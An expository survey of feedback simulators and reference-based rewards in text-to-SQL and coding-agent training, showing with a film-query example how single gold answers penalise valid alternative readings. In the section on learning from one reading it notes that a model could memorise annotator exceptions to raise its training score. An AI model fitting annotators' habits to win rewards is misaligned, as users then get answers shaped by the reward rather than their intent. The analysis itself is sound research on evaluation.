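# Feedback simulators built on one reference program, and requests that have several valid readings

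## What the simulator knows, and what the request leaves open

A feedback simulator is a program that stands in for a person in training or testing a language model that writes code or database queries. It may write corrections in plain English or answer the model's questions, but often it only returns a score. Many simulators rely on a single reference answer that a human annotator wrote beforehand, and they count differences from it as mistakes. This rule is sensible when a request has only one meaning, but a request with several meanings can have correct answers that differ from the reference.

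Most of the evidence on this problem comes from text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. SQL is useful for studying ambiguity because two meanings of a question become two queries, and anyone can run both and compare the results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking a question N and a database D and producing a query Q whose output table, Q(D), answers N. The model also receives the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. For training and testing, an annotator writes one reference query per question, called the gold query, which developers treat as the correct translation.

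### Why developers simulate the feedback

Human feedback is slow to collect. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) is about systems that explain their query to the user in plain language. The user replies with a sentence describing what is wrong, and an error-correction model revises the query. Training that model takes thousands of such sentences. For SPLASH, the dataset that Yan and colleagues started from, ten crowd workers wrote the feedback and needed about six minutes per sentence. At that rate, the 6,829 training examples would take roughly 680 hours. The sentences also describe the mistakes of one particular model, so they may be of little use for the next model.

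Reinforcement learning needs even more feedback, because the model makes many attempts at each task and training raises the probability of the attempts that earn a high reward. Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant way to train text-to-SQL systems in *Reward Blindness*. Paying people to grade every attempt isn't feasible, but a program can run each attempt and the gold query and compare their results.

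That comparison is execution match. For a generated query P, a gold query Q and a test database D:

EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same rows, and 0 otherwise.

BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, uses this form of the check, which ignores row order and duplicate rows. *Progress-SQL* (2026) calls the same 0-or-1 comparison the standard reward. Comparing the text of the two queries would be much cruder because, as *EXPO-SQL* (2026) points out, many different queries produce the same result.

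### One request, two correct results

*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions that stay ambiguous even to someone who can see the database. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) illustrates a training method with one of these questions, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The original database spreads films and genres over several tables, but one small table is enough to show the problem.

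| Title | Genre | Budget (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Horror | 20 |
| B | Horror | 5 |
| C | Thriller | 20 |
| D | Thriller | 8 |
| E | Comedy | 20 |

If the budget applies to both genres, the query is:

```sql
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20;
```

It returns A and C. If the budget applies only to thrillers, the parentheses go:

```sql
SELECT title FROM films
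WHERE genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20;
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so this version selects every horror film, plus only the thrillers that cost 20 million. It returns A, B and C, and differs from the other version only in film B, the cheap horror film.

Linguists call this attachment ambiguity. The phrase "with a 20M budget" can attach to the whole list or only to the last noun. Each query implements one reading, a precise meaning that the request can reasonably have. For their benchmark, Saparina and Lapata formally define a question as ambiguous if, given the database, it corresponds to at least two queries whose results differ in more than layout or format. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires the interpretations to be equally likely. The looser definition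 is better for building a simulator, because a user who intends the less common reading still wants a correct answer to it.

Suppose the annotator took the budget to cover both genres. Then the first query is the gold query, and the second is a valid alternative because it correctly implements a reasonable reading that the annotator did not record.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A model's query can differ from the gold query for four reasons, only one of which is a model error. For each reason, the table shows an example of the condition that follows WHERE.

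| Case | Model's condition | Model's result | Gold result | Execution match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different formulation of the same reading | `genre IN ('Horror', 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` | A, C | A, C | 1 |
| Valid alternative | `genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20` | A, B, C | A, C | 0 |
| Wrong answer | `budget = 20` | A, C, E | A, C | 0 |
| Error in the gold query | `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` | A, C | A | 0 |

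In the last row, the model's query is correct and the annotator's is wrong. The annotator wrote the condition `(genre = 'Horror' OR 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`, which looks plausible in English. SQLite, the engine that runs BIRD's test databases, treats the bare word 'Thriller' as false, so the query leaves out the thrillers and returns only A. Klopfenstein and colleagues found the same mistake in a BIRD gold query about patients with abnormal laboratory values. All ten text-to-SQL systems they examined produced queries that were not equivalent to it.

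Execution match separates the different formulation from the other three cases, but only when the two queries lay out their results in the same way. If the model returns the budget next to the title, the rows no longer match. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives column order as a common cause of such false rejections. The valid alternative, the wrong answer and the correct answer to a faulty gold query all score 0, so the score cannot distinguish them. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues note that partial errors also score 0, so a query with perfect structure that filters on 'Female' where the database stores 'F' scores the same as a complete fabrication.

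The check can also fail in the other direction, because its result depends on which rows are in the database. If film B is deleted, both readings return A and C, so the valid alternative passes. A query for every non-comedy film with a budget of 20 also returns A and C, and it would pass until somebody added a drama with the same budget. To find such coincidences, Klopfenstein and colleagues built a tool that searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which two queries give different results. The system that ranked first of the ten under ordinary execution match scored 71.32% on BIRD's 1,533 development questions, but 57.82% under the stricter check. The difference is 207 queries that matched the gold query's results on the official database but not on another database.

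One question the search found asks how many male patients tested in certain years and then diagnosed with Behcet disease did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts examinations and the model's query counts distinct patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues judge both defensible, the first as a measure of the hospital's workload and the second as a count of people. So valid alternatives occur in ordinary benchmarks as well as purpose-built ones, and whether execution match rejects them can depend on the data in the benchmark's database.

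Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the top system's queries that their tool had distinguished from the gold query. They attributed 10% of the differences to an ambiguous question and 26% to a wrong prediction. In most of the rest, the gold query was wrong. All 50 queries had already passed ordinary execution match, so the sample provides little information about queries that fail it.

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to examining the rejected queries. It introduces a metric, also called ROSE, that uses language models to judge whether a query answers the question, and compares those judgments with execution match on 500 BIRD questions. Gold errors accounted for about 45% of the disagreements and ambiguous questions for about 10%. On BIRD, then, ambiguity appears to be the smaller problem, and a developer who blames it for every suspicious rejection will mostly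 be wrong. The 10% may be too low, though. A language model flagged the ambiguous questions, and manual checks on a separate validation set confirmed 91% of its flags but did not measure how many ambiguous questions it missed.

### The gold query as an input, or only as a source of labels

A simulator is reference-conditioned if it receives the gold query whenever it produces feedback. Execution match and the correction simulator of Yan and colleagues both work this way. The correction simulator's inputs include the user's question, the model's wrong query and the gold query, and it writes a sentence explaining how to get from the wrong query to the gold one. If the gold query is the one that returns A, B and C, the simulator would probably produce something like "apply the budget to the horror films too", which a user who meant the budget for thrillers only would not write.

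In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reward without a reference as R(q, r), a function of the user's query q and the model's response r. They write a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the ground-truth answer. They describe the reference-based form as widely adopted in training reasoning models, well beyond SQL.

In reference-trained feedback, the gold query supplies the training labels but is not given to the simulator during scoring. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026) built a scorer of this type in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*. They sampled 32 candidate queries for each training question, ran them, and discarded any that failed to run. They labelled each remaining candidate Yes if its result matched the gold result and No otherwise, which produced 82,640 labelled queries on BIRD. They then trained a language model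 to predict the label from only the schema, the question and the candidate, and used the probability of Yes as the candidate's score.

Annotators' choices still affect a scorer that runs without the gold query, because they determine its training labels. If the film request were in the training data, the query returning A, B and C would be labeled No, and the scorer would learn from that label. But the scorer can only reproduce choices that are predictable from the question and the schema. If annotators had split evenly over requests of this shape, a well-fitted scorer should give both readings middling scores. Under execution match, only the reading the annotator picked for each request would still count as correct.

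Tritto and colleagues used their scorer to choose among 32 candidates and reached 68.90% on BIRD's development set, against 66.95% for picking the most frequent result. Both figures measure execution match with the gold queries. Some of the gain may therefore come from better guesses about annotators' habits rather than better SQL, and we can't tell how much from these figures.

A simulator can also receive the gold query without treating it as the only right answer. In ROSE, one language model first judges the query from the question and the database alone. If it approves the query, a second model uses the gold query as evidence against that approval, but may still conclude that both queries are valid interpretations of an ambiguous question. On 585 queries labelled by human experts, the best version of ROSE agreed with the experts 91.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% for execution match.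 Pei and colleagues kept only the cases on which two experts agreed, which they acknowledge may under-represent ambiguous questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well ROSE judges valid alternatives than of how well it judges other kinds of mismatch.

### What can a model learn from one reading?

Saparina and Lapata note that standard datasets often provide only one interpretation of a request, even when several queries are equally plausible. What does a model learn when only the annotator's reading is rewarded and nothing in the request indicates which reading that was?

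Suppose there are 100 requests of the same form as the film request, and annotators applied the budget to both genres in 70 and only to the last genre in 30, with nothing in the wording to distinguish the two groups. A model that always applies the budget to both genres scores 70 points, while one that mixes the readings in the annotators' proportions averages 58 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). The reward therefore favours giving the majority reading every time, even in the 30 cases where the annotator meant something else. A model with enough capacity might memorise those 30 exceptions, which would raise its training score but not help it interpret the next request. Neither outcome depends on what users mean. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* makes a corresponding point about evaluation: if the input lacks the information needed to determine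 one specific query, failing to produce that query is not necessarily a limitation of the model.

The habit becomes harder to notice after release. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) observes that live users' questions come without a gold query. Execution match therefore has nothing to compare the answers with.

Some evidence suggests that models learn annotators' habits. Pei and colleagues found that systems built by prompting a general model score much higher on ROSE than on execution match. The gap is smaller for fine-tuned systems, which have had extra training on text-to-SQL data. They conclude that models learn the dataset's stylistic conventions through fine-tuning. The fairer comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter systems with similar execution scores, where the gap is 11.7 points for Alpha-SQL, which relies on prompting, and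 6.8 for CSC-SQL, which is fine-tuned. The widest contrast in their results, between GPT-5 (88.9% on ROSE, 55.7% on execution match) and much weaker fine-tuned systems, is a poor guide because weak systems make plain errors that both metrics reject.

That fits their explanation, but "conventions" here covers column order and value formatting as well as the choice between readings. Only a small part of the disagreements involved ambiguous questions. To isolate the choice of reading, researchers need requests with every reasonable reading written down and a query for each.

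## Building simulated corrections from a gold query

Yan and colleagues' correction simulator generates the sentence that a dissatisfied user might type after seeing a wrong query. It uses a small language model that few developers would choose today. But Yan and colleagues describe every step from gold query to sentence, so we can see where the annotator's reading enters and whether any later step could check it.

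### The human corrections underneath

The simulator was trained on SPLASH, the set of crowd-written corrections. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, built SPLASH from Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark that covers 200 databases. They trained Seq2Struct, a text-to-SQL model (or parser), on 80% of Spider's training questions, ran it on the other 20%, and repeated this with different splits. They kept the generated queries that failed exact set match, which compares a query's components with those of the gold query and ignores their order. Unlike execution match, this check doesn't run the queries, so it also rejects some that are written differently but compute the same thing.

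The crowd workers knew no SQL. Each saw the question, an overview of the tables with two example rows, and a plain-English explanation of the parser's query, which a program generated from 57 templates. They saw neither the parser's SQL nor the gold query. If the explained steps answered the question, they could tick a box labelled "All steps are correct". Otherwise they wrote a correction of at most 15 words.

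Annotators could therefore mark a query as correct instead of correcting it, and they did so for 279 (5.6%) of the 4,982 queries that had failed exact set match. Elgohary and colleagues examined these by hand and agreed with the annotators 95.5% of the time. They describe the queries as equivalent to the gold ones, as when one query uses "price between 10 and 20" and the other uses a pair of inequalities.

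The paper reports no query that implemented a different reading, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the instructions told annotators at the outset that "something is wrong with the steps" and the paper treats its questions as fully specified. For a second parser, EditSQL, the team sampled 200 supposed mistakes and found that 21 had "alternative correct parses". The paper doesn't say whether those 21 were equivalent to the gold query or implemented other readings.

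Elgohary and colleagues note in a footnote that in real use, the gold query is the one the user finally approves. In SPLASH, however, a Spider annotator had set the gold query before anyone gave feedback.

### From two queries to one sentence

The simulator receives the question, the schema, the explanation of the parser's query, and a representation of how that query differs from the gold one. Yan and colleagues tried three representations and fine-tuned a separate copy of T5 for each. T5 is a pretrained language model that turns one text into another.

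One example is the question "How many dogs went through any treatments?" The parser counted the rows in a table of breeds, while the gold query counts the distinct dog IDs in the table of treatments.

| Variant | How the input represents the difference | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| CWQES | The correct and wrong queries in full | 0.491 |
| DQES | A list of edits: in FROM, replace breeds with treatments; in SELECT, replace the row count with a count of distinct dog IDs | 0.518 |
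| TQES | The same edits in template wording, such as "use treatments table in place of breeds table" | 0.535 |

The first variant has to work out the difference itself. On this example, its feedback covered only the change of table and left out the count of distinct dogs. The template variant mostly has to paraphrase, and it produced "use treatments table and also find the number of distinct dog id".

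The edit format comes from *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021), a system that turns a user's correction into changes to a query. A program splits the parser's query and the gold query into clauses and matches the items within each clause exactly. It marks unmatched items in the parser's query for removal and unmatched items in the gold query for addition. The total number of removals and additions is the edit size, which later serves as a measure of how wrong the parser's query was.

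All three variants work from the same pair of queries. Templates help the simulator describe the difference more completely than raw queries do, but none of the inputs indicates whether the difference is an error.

### Scoring the sentence against the template

To choose between the variants, Yan and colleagues needed a way to score feedback. Existing measures were poorly suited to this. BLEU, for instance, counts the word sequences that two texts share, so its score may barely change when a sentence names the wrong column. The team instead trained an evaluator that compares a simulated sentence with the template sentence for the same pair of queries.

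The evaluator uses a language model called RoBERTa to represent each word, or piece of a word, as a vector. If the template has N such tokens and the candidate sentence has M, it computes the cosine similarity A(n, m) between every template token n and candidate token m. The basic score is then:

precision = (1/M) Σₘ maxₙ A(n, m)

recall = (1/N) Σₙ maxₘ A(n, m)

score = (precision + recall) / 2

Precision falls when the sentence contains something with no counterpart in the template, and recall falls when the sentence omits part of the template. During training, a correction written by a SPLASH annotator has to score higher than corrupted copies in which a program has replaced column names, table names or values with random ones.

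The evaluator is good at detecting such corruption. Yan and colleagues had it rank each human sentence among 50 corrupted ones and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the human sentence always comes first. The evaluator scored 0.88, against 0.57 for BLEU. But it had been trained on the same kind of corrupted sentences, and a random column is a much cruder error than a correction towards the wrong reading.

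Agreement with people was far lower. Graduate students in computer science rated the three variants' sentences on 50 examples, and the evaluator's ranking had a correlation of only 0.19 with theirs. BLEU's correlation was even weaker, at 0.03. The students also saw the correct query and rated how well each sentence matched the intended correction, so even a correlation of 1 would have shown only agreement about how to reach the gold query, not whether a user would want that query.

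The scores for the variants are also somewhat circular, because TQES receives the template as an input and the evaluator then compares its output with that template. TQES scored 0.497 when trained on just 5% of SPLASH, slightly above CWQES trained on all of it. This could be because the template makes the task much easier, as Yan and colleagues argue, or because the evaluator favours sentences that stay close to the template's wording, and the scores fit both explanations.

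Yan and colleagues preferred templates to human sentences as the standard because they found the human sentences sometimes inaccurate or incomplete. The dogs example supports their choice, because the annotator asked for the right table but forgot to ask for distinct dogs, so a dog treated twice would be counted twice. But when a question is ambiguous, this policy makes a person who disagrees with the gold query look the same as one who made a mistake.

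### The film request, stage by stage

The film request from the previous section needs a small change before it can go through this pipeline. The two queries there contain the same three conditions and differ only in a pair of parentheses. The edit format lists conditions one by one and has no operation for moving a parenthesis, so it would probably find nothing to correct. Suppose instead that the annotator wrote the gold query by repeating the budget:

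```sql
SELECT title FROM films
WHERE genre = 'Horror' AND budget = 20
   OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20;
```

This still returns A and C. The parser still applies the budget only to thrillers and returns A, B and C. The sentences in the table below are illustrations in the style of the published examples.

| Stage | What the pipeline uses | What happens to the valid alternative |
|---|---|---|
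| Selecting mistakes | Exact set match with the gold query | Three conditions against four, so it counts as a mistake |
| Computing edits | Items in each clause | Add the condition `budget = 20` |
| Filling the template | The edit | "Also consider the budget equals 20 condition" |
| Writing the feedback | Template, question, explanation and schema | "Make sure the horror films have a budget of 20 too" |
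| Scoring the feedback | Feedback and template | A high score, because the feedback asks for the template's change |
| Training the correction model | The gold query as the target output | The model learns to replace the valid alternative |
| Measuring success | Exact set match with the gold query | 1 if the model abandons the parser's reading, 0 if it keeps it |

This trace is an inference from the design. Yan and colleagues did not test ambiguous requests or report how often their simulator "corrects" valid alternatives.

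The first stage determines whether the parser's reading is wrong, and every later stage relies on that result. The evaluator can't check whether the question allows the parser's reading, because it receives only two sentences, the template and the candidate, and not the question itself. If a simulated user replied "that's right, I only meant the thrillers", the reply would share little with the template and would probably score poorly, much like a request for the wrong column. Adding the question to the inputs would not be enough, because the training examples always treat the template's change as the right one.

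In the original SPLASH collection, an annotator might have stopped the process by ticking the box, but for the film query this would have been partly luck. The explanation templates follow the SQL closely, so the explanation would read something like "find the title of films table for which genre equals Horror or genre equals Thriller and budget equals 20", which is as ambiguous as the request. An annotator with either reading in mind could accept it, including one who would have objected to film B in the results.

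The simulator has no way to approve a query, and it learned only from examples in which somebody had written a correction. Yan and colleagues ran EditSQL on Spider's training questions, collected its mismatches by a procedure similar to SPLASH's, and generated feedback for about 2,400 of them. If the rate of 21 in 200 held for this set, roughly 250 of the feedback sentences would correct a query that was already right. That is a rough extrapolation from a small sample of different questions, and many of the 250 queries would be equivalent to the gold query rather than other readings of the question. A builder could measure the real figure with little work by having people judge a sample of mismatches before generating any feedback.

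Yan and colleagues also removed examples whose correction would add or delete a whole subquery, because the human feedback on them was noisy. One such question asks "What are the names of all cities and states?" The gold query puts cities and states in a single column, while the parser returned them side by side in two. Many users would accept either. The recorded feedback, which Yan and colleagues present as an example of noise, is a remark that the sentence to be paraphrased was incomplete. The two results differ mostly in layout, so they may not reflect different readings of the question. But a filter like this can remove cases where the problem was treating the parser's output as an error. Yan and colleagues applied it to the test set too, so the final scores don't cover those cases.

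In NL-EDIT, Elgohary and colleagues also generated the mistakes automatically. Their program starts from a gold query, applies up to four random edits, and writes template feedback that reverses them. Deleting the first budget condition from the gold query above, for example, would produce the thrillers-only query, and the feedback would be a request to restore the condition. The program produced 50,000 query-feedback pairs without human review, and pretraining on them raised correction accuracy on SPLASH from 35.01% to 41.17%.

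### What the accuracy gains count

Yan and colleagues used the simulated feedback to train their correction model, which is also based on T5. Correction accuracy is the share of revised queries that pass exact set match with the gold query.

| Training data | SPLASH test set | EditSQL test set |
|---|---|---|
| SPLASH | 31.15% | 25.70% |
| SPLASH plus template feedback for EditSQL | 31.15% | 25.70% |
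| SPLASH plus simulated feedback for EditSQL | 33.10% | 29.22% |

Both test sets contain feedback from people. The template feedback covers the same EditSQL mistakes but brings no gain, so the natural wording seems to matter. The improvement is modest, at 17 more corrected queries on the 870 SPLASH test examples, and Yan and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed. The improvement is larger on EditSQL, as one would expect, because the new sentences describe that parser's mistakes. Similarly, NL-EDIT was trained mainly on Seq2Struct's mistakes and corrected 41.1% of them, but only 21.3% of the mistakes of a stronger parser, RAT-SQL.

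These gains are good evidence that simulated sentences teach a model to reach the gold query from a human correction. They can't show whether the model also learned to overturn valid alternatives, because the metric rewards that too. A softer metric from NL-EDIT has the same property. It measures progress for each example as:

Progress = (edit size before correction − edit size after correction) / edit size before correction

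The film query starts one edit away from the gold query. Adding the budget condition gives (1 − 0)/1, or 100% progress, while leaving the original query, which is also valid, unchanged gives 0%.

Another NL-EDIT experiment suggests how a model could absorb this preference. With the user's feedback removed from its input, the system still corrected 19.81% of the test examples. Elgohary and colleagues explain that it had learned which errors parsers make systematically. This is useful when the errors are real, but if a parser regularly chose a valid reading that annotators avoided, that choice would also look like a systematic error. The model could then learn to reverse it without any feedback from the user.

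### A perfect user and 24 real ones

A simulated user can also test a finished system. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces STEPS, which explains a query one clause at a time and lets the user edit the explanation. STEPS then regenerates only the clauses whose explanations changed.

For their automated tests, Tian and colleagues wrote a script that simulates a user who finds every error and describes every correction clearly. The script compares each clause of the generated query with the gold query. When a clause is superfluous, the script deletes its explanation. When a clause is missing or different, the script generates an explanation from the correct clause, runs it through a paraphrasing tool, and inserts it in the right place. With these corrections, the accuracy of EditSQL's queries on Spider's development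 set rose from 57.6% to 97.9%, measured by exact set match.

The script uses the gold query both to find the error and to word the correction. The 97.9% figure therefore measures how reliably STEPS can turn a paraphrased description of the answer back into SQL. Tian and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound and, in their limitations section, call the simulation "not representative of real-world use".

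They also tested STEPS with 24 people, who had ten minutes for eight tasks. On average, participants completed 6.7 tasks and got 5.7 right, or about 86% of those they completed and 71% of those assigned. The gap between these results and 97.9% doesn't cleanly measure how much the simulator overestimates success, because the participants had a time limit, wrote their own initial questions, and faced equal numbers of easy, medium, hard and extra-hard tasks.

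Tian and colleagues say the simulation leaves out human error. Different readings of a request could have the same effect, and the study's figures do not separate the two. The paper does mention one kind of ambiguity. When several tables had a column of the same name, participants who overlooked this might not say which table they meant. The perfect user never leaves this out, because it already has the gold clause. Given the film request, it would replace the thrillers-only condition with the annotator's, and STEPS would probably get full marks even though the wording does not settle which condition was meant.

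### What has replaced the fine-tuned T5

More recent systems do the same job with large language models, which need no training on human corrections. In *MAGIC*, Askari, Poelitz and Tang (2024) prompt one model with a question, a query labelled "Correct SQL" and another labelled "Incorrect SQL", and ask it to list the mistakes. A second model receives this list under the label "Expert Human Feedback" and revises the query. The cycle repeats until the revised query returns the gold result or five rounds have passed.

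MAGIC then condenses the successful feedback, ten items at a time, into general written guidelines for a text-to-SQL system. The system doesn't need a gold query to use them. On BIRD's development set, the guidelines raised execution accuracy from 56.52% to 58.55%, while guidelines written by human experts lowered it to 55.80%. Askari and colleagues attribute the gain to better coverage of the system's mistakes. However, the method would record an annotator's habit in the same way as a real mistake. If several training questions resembled the film request, the guidelines might include a rule such as "apply a final condition to every item in a list". A developer could at least read such a rule and delete it, which is much harder with a preference stored in a model's weights.

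*SQLCritic* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2025) brings back something like SPLASH's tick box. Its training data includes queries with the comment "This SQL query is correct", but only queries that return the gold result get this comment. For other queries, GPT-4 compares each clause with the gold query and writes a critique. Another model revises the query using only this critique, and Chen and colleagues keep the critique if the revision returns the gold result.

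This is a sensible test of whether a critique is clear enough to act on, but for the film query it would keep a critique that asks for the budget on horror films and discard one that defends the parser's reading. Chen and colleagues use the surviving critiques to train a 14-billion-parameter critic that receives the question and the query but not the gold query. This turns reference-conditioned feedback into a reference-trained critic, but the critic's training data still includes no valid alternative labelled as correct.

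Many correction systems no longer simulate a user's comment. The survey *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that run a query and revise it in response to the database's errors and results. *ACTS-SQL* (2026) uses this feedback, the schema and a description of the user's intent, with instructions to make minimal edits and avoid speculative assumptions. Execution feedback gives less reason to change a valid alternative, since the film query runs without an error. Simulated users are still common in tests of dialogue. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), the model that answers clarifying questions receives the gold SQL and a list of the request's ambiguous points.

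Even when the corrector never sees the gold query, the evaluation can still depend on it. *MIRA* (2026), a correction method, withholds the gold query from the corrector and warns that the corrector must not spoil a query that is already correct, but it defines correctness as execution match with the gold query. By that definition, a corrector fails if it leaves the thrillers-only query unchanged, even though that query is a reasonable reading of the request.

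## Simulated users and tests derived from a reference program

A developer can compare two SQL queries by running both on one database. Other code is harder to compare because a function may have to handle thousands of inputs and a bug fix may touch several files. Developers therefore rely on tests, which usually come from the same source as one solution. Some developers also show that solution to a language model that plays the user, much as the simulators of SQL corrections received the gold query.

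### A collaborator who has the finished program

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark for this kind of collaboration, and a training method also called SWEET-RL. In ColBench's programming tasks, an agent (the model being trained or tested) writes a Python function of up to 50 lines. It sees the function's signature and a general description that omits many details, such as what to do in edge cases. A second language model plays the human collaborator. It sees the reference function and uses it to answer the agent's questions in brief plain English, without writing code. After at most ten rounds, ten hidden unit tests call the agent's function and check what it returns. The reward is 1 if the function passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise.

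The other tasks ask for a web page of about 100 lines of HTML. The agent can submit a draft in every round, and the simulated collaborator compares it with a reference page and describes the differences. A model called CLIP turns an image of each page into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If the description doesn't mention a colour scheme, a page can still lose points for using different colours.

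Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator may have only a general idea of the product, but they think assuming a clear reference is reasonable and makes the benchmark much more reliable. The simulated user can look up an answer instead of inventing one, and the score doesn't depend on anybody's taste. The setup also costs little because it needs only model calls and software to run the code or display the page.

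Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted with excerpts of web text, wrote the functions, descriptions and tests for the programming tasks, so the reference functions don't record what any person wanted. Zhou and colleagues kept a task only if the function passed the tests, and they inspected the 1,000 test tasks by hand. The automatic filter confirms that the function and tests agree, but not that someone who gave the description would want every detail of the function.

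### Training with a critic that sees the answer

A ten-round conversation earns a single reward at the end, so the agent can't easily learn which of its messages helped. SWEET-RL trains a critic, another language model, to score each message separately. The critic receives the reference solution, while the agent sees only the conversation.

Let oₜ be the conversation before turn t, aₜ the agent's message of L tokens, and c the reference solution. The critic's score is:

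A(oₜ, aₜ, c) = (1/L) Σₗ log [ π_θ(aₜˡ | oₜ, aₜ^{<l}, c) / π_ref(aₜˡ | oₜ, aₜ^{<l}, c) ]

Here π_θ is the probability that the critic assigns to each token, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model it started from. The score is positive when training has made the message more probable. To train the critic, Zhou and colleagues pair two conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward (+) than the other (−), and minimise:

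loss = −log σ( β Σₜ A⁺ₜ − β Σₜ A⁻ₜ )

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. This raises the scores of messages in the better conversation and lowers those in the worse one.

The second stage trains the agent. For each turn, the agent generates 16 possible messages and the critic ranks them. The training program draws a preferred message from the top half and a rejected one from the bottom half. It then applies DPO, which makes preferred messages more likely relative to rejected ones.

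| Model and method | Programming: all tests passed | Web pages: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no conversation | 16.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, with conversation | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no conversation | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with conversation | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

The win rate is the share of tasks on which a model's page is closer to the reference than the page GPT-4o made through conversation. With SWEET-RL, a small model matches GPT-4o on programming, but only if the critic can see the reference. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the reference from the critic, the success rate fell from 40.4% to 31.2%, below that of the simpler DPO method.

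These results do not show whether the trained agent asks better questions or makes better guesses. One model wrote all the reference functions, so it probably handled edge cases in similar ways across the training and test tasks, and an agent could learn these patterns without asking anything. Running the trained agent with no conversation would help distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison includes that condition only for models without this training.

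### A detail the agent never asks about

Suppose the description asks for a function that returns the average rating of a list of films, and some films have no rating. The reference program counts a missing rating as zero, while the agent's program leaves unrated films out.

```python
# Reference
def average_rating(films):
    return sum(f["rating"] or 0 for f in films) / len(films)

# Agent
def average_rating(films):
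    rated = [f["rating"] for f in films if f["rating"] is not None]
    return sum(rated) / len(rated)
```

For two films rated 8 and 6 and one without a rating, the reference returns about 4.67 and the agent's function returns 7. If the agent asks what to do with unrated films, the simulated user can find the answer in the reference and reply that they count as zero. Then only one reading is correct, and the argument for a clear reference holds as Zhou and colleagues intend.

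If the agent doesn't ask, it fails any hidden test that includes an unrated film, and one failed test reduces the reward to 0. This is fair if the user wanted zeros, and it gives the agent a reason to ask next time. But many users would prefer the agent's version, and others wouldn't care. ColBench can't easily represent a user who doesn't care, because its simulated user answers from a program, and a program has to do something with every input. Questions also carry no penalty within the ten rounds, so an agent trained this way may learn to ask about details that a real user would rather leave to it.

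Missing details seem to matter a great deal, since GPT-4o's success rate on programming rose by 24 points when it could ask questions. Some of the functions it wrote without asking may have been valid readings of the description, but a reward of 0, like a failed execution match, doesn't distinguish them from mistakes. People would have to judge the failed functions against the description alone to find out how many were valid.

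### A reviewer who has the reference solution

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) gives the simulated user a larger role. Its tasks come from existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which agents try to resolve bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. The simulated user receives the full task description and the reference solution. After each turn, it also sees the agent's reply and a diff of the lines the agent has changed.

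The simulated user plays one of three roles, which Brehme and colleagues based on patterns in recorded sessions with real users. The Expert Nitpicker makes precise corrections, the Vague Requester gives broad instructions, and the Mind Changer reverses its goal partway through. Another model checks that each message fits the task, the role and a list of planned subtasks. The agent succeeds if it passes the benchmark's original tests.

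Three of the published conversations are about a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without a simulated user, the agent fixed the bug by changing one line, which matched the reference solution. With the Vague Requester, it appears to have made the same change in its first turn. The simulated user replied that this "might help with simple cases" and told the agent to make sure every combination worked. The agent then restructured the code and broke 10 of the 13 tests that had passed before. The simulated user said the result looked fine.

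The Nitpicker first told the agent to move its code to a different file and undo an unrelated configuration change. Brehme and colleagues call both genuine problems. The configuration change clearly was one, but the agent hadn't managed to run the tests, so the conversation doesn't show whether the code in the first file worked. The agent then wrote the one-line fix, and the Nitpicker told it to select the matrix cells differently. Both versions select the same cells in Astropy's code, so the rewrite didn't change the result.

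In two of the three conversations, a simulated user who had the reference solution asked for changes to a fix that already seemed to match it. The roles partly explain this, since a nitpicker is supposed to find something to correct. The three conversations concern a single bug, and the wider pilot had only 11 tasks. The agent succeeded on four with the Nitpicker, four with the Mind Changer and three with the Vague Requester, compared with three with no simulated user. Brehme and colleagues call the results preliminary.

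They also propose measuring wasted work, which includes edits to any file that the reference run did not change. A correct fix in a different file could pass every test and still count as waste.

### Goals taken from a real user's session

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) starts from a recorded session between a developer and a coding agent instead of a reference solution. The goal is to replay the session with a new agent, but the developer's recorded messages may no longer fit. For example, a complaint about an early commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

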